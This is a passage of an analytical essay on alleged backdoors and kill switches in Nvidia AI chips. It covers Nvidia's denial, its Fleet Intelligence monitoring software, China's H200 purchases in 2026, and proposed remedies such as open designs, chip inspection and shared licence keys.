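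The quoted accusation relies on those unnamed experts and cites no test of a chip. It may have grown out of American proposals, since RAND and CNAS had published their licensing schemes the year before and Foster's plan to stop diverted chips from booting was already public. If so, the proposals damaged trust in Nvidia's chips before anyone had built the proposed controls. The regulator may also have wanted a bargaining point or an argument for buying Chinese chips.

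Nvidia answered within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the company's GPUs have any of the three and argues that they never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

The argument is partly about security. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and NVIDIA says it would be perverse to add flaws on purpose. Good security uses several layers so that no single weak point can shut down a system, as a kill switch could.

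NVIDIA also objects to controls that could disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". Some people had compared a kill switch to the feature that lets a phone's owner erase it remotely. NVIDIA replies that the phone feature is optional software that the user controls, whereas a switch wired into a chip is permanent and outside the user's control. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

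None of this could prove to China that the H20 had no hidden functions. Schoen described the problem in 2003, crediting Ruediger Weiss with asking how owners can know that hardware matches its published specification. Security hardware is especially hard to check because it holds secrets and could leak them inside its normal output, such as an attestation certificate. Even a sincere blog post from the manufacturer does not help owners check for such leaks.

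### Optional software and fixed hardware

In its statement, NVIDIA treats software as something users know about and control, and a hardwired switch as something they don't. In practice, controls do not always divide this way. The password lock on an ATA drive is built into the drive, but owners can leave it off. NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining worked partly through software, and the company announced it in advance, but buyers could not switch it off.

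Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, is a harder test because it was optional until the company made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would keep visiting customers to check that chips were where they should be.

As far as anyone has reported, Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip, so Nvidia has not broken its word on kill switches. Nvidia's customers also know about Fleet Intelligence. But a neocloud that has built its business on Nvidia's GPUs cannot easily refuse it, so "optional software features, controlled by the user" is no longer an accurate description. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) warned Intel that such technology could reduce owners' control even when they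 had to opt in.

The parking-brake comparison has a similar weakness. American lenders fit some cars with devices that stop the engine from starting when the borrower misses a payment. The borrower agrees to this in the loan contract, often because no one else will lend. Many people dislike the practice, but the borrower knows about the device and gives a kind of consent. The same would be true of buyers under a publicly announced compute licence, and NVIDIA's remarks about secret backdoors would not apply to it.

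The distinction between software and hardware still has some merit. A customer who deleted Fleet Intelligence might lose Nvidia's goodwill and future deliveries, but the GPUs would keep computing. The owner of a chip with embedded off-switches can't remove them in the same way. It matters most to owners that a device keeps working after they refuse outside control, and a fixed circuit is the surest way to make it stop, though not the only one.

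### What China has bought since

Chinese purchases after the H20 dispute are the closest thing to a test of how much distrust affects sales. In January 2026 the US eased its rules for the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and began to consider export applications case by case. But Tom's Hardware reported that China would keep American AI chips out of the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies on security grounds.

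Private companies did not get many chips either. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com had American approval but that Beijing's hesitation had stalled every purchase. TrendForce linked the hesitation to fears that large imports would weaken China's efforts to develop its own chips.

According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors that the shipments had stopped, but did not explain why or say whether they would resume. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

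By then, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That was 80% of the 750,000 chips Washington had allowed, with up to 75,000 for each of ten approved Chinese buyers. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The ban on military and government use looks like distrust, since those buyers have the most to fear from a remote shutdown. The limits on Alibaba and Tencent look more like industrial policy. The two motives are hard to separate because either would lead a government to buy fewer American chips. The episode therefore can't show how many sales Nvidia lost to suspicion of a backdoor. It does suggest that proving the H20 had no backdoor would not have been enough to open the Chinese market.

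China depends on the United States for chips even when the chips have no built-in controls. Washington can refuse to license the next shipment, as it did with the H20. A kill switch would extend that power to chips China has already paid for.

### Remedies, and the owners they would satisfy

Clipper's method was secret, a fault that publishing a chip's design would remove. The GNU Project's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* calls for documentation of every interface through which software controls the machine, and it counts a computer as disloyal if Intel's remote-management system is active in it. An open design such as Caliptra would probably satisfy a company that is content to let outside experts read it, but it would not satisfy a government that suspects the factory of building something other than the published design.

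A government that suspected a hidden switch in its chips could take some of them apart. If the maker had put the switch in every chip, inspectors would need to open only one, and the main difficulty would be recognising the switch among billions of transistors. A published design would help because inspectors could compare the chip with it, but a later firmware update might still add functions. China has laboratories that could attempt such an inspection, while a smaller state or a hospital would have to trust somebody else's laboratory.

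Neither remedy helps owners who know about a control and want to turn it off. Unlike Schoen's override, a visible off setting lets others tell that the owner has used it. It suits private owners, who could run any software they liked and accept that some services would turn them away. It might also work for location reports. A company that switched them off could expect an inspection, but its GPUs would keep running in the meantime. Hedrick's lock for copy protection and Linux's filter for security commands offered drive owners much the same trade-off. A compute licence cannot have an off setting, because a chip that ran at full speed with the check turned off would not need a licence.

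Consent in the sales contract works best for large companies. A cloud provider that buys 100,000 GPUs can negotiate for notice before a shutdown, a right of appeal and compensation for mistakes, while a hospital that buys eight will get the standard terms. Someone who buys a GPU second-hand never agreed to the contract, but the control still works on it. A contract protects a foreign state only if a court will enforce it, and few governments would rely on an American court to overrule an American security decision.

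Sharing control of the keys would mainly reassure states, and only those that hold a key. If any two of five holders can renew a licence and all five must approve a new rule, a state with a key would need the support of only one other holder to keep its chips running, and could veto any new rule. That might be enough for a government to accept the control under a treaty. Private owners would gain less. An arbitrary refusal would be less likely, but governments would still decide whether to renew their licences.

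Sharing keys cannot answer this objection when a licence is meant to enforce export controls. If China held one of the keys, it could renew the licences of smuggled chips with the help of another keyholder, so the United States would not give it one. Without a key, China would have no more reason to trust the chips than it had in 2025.
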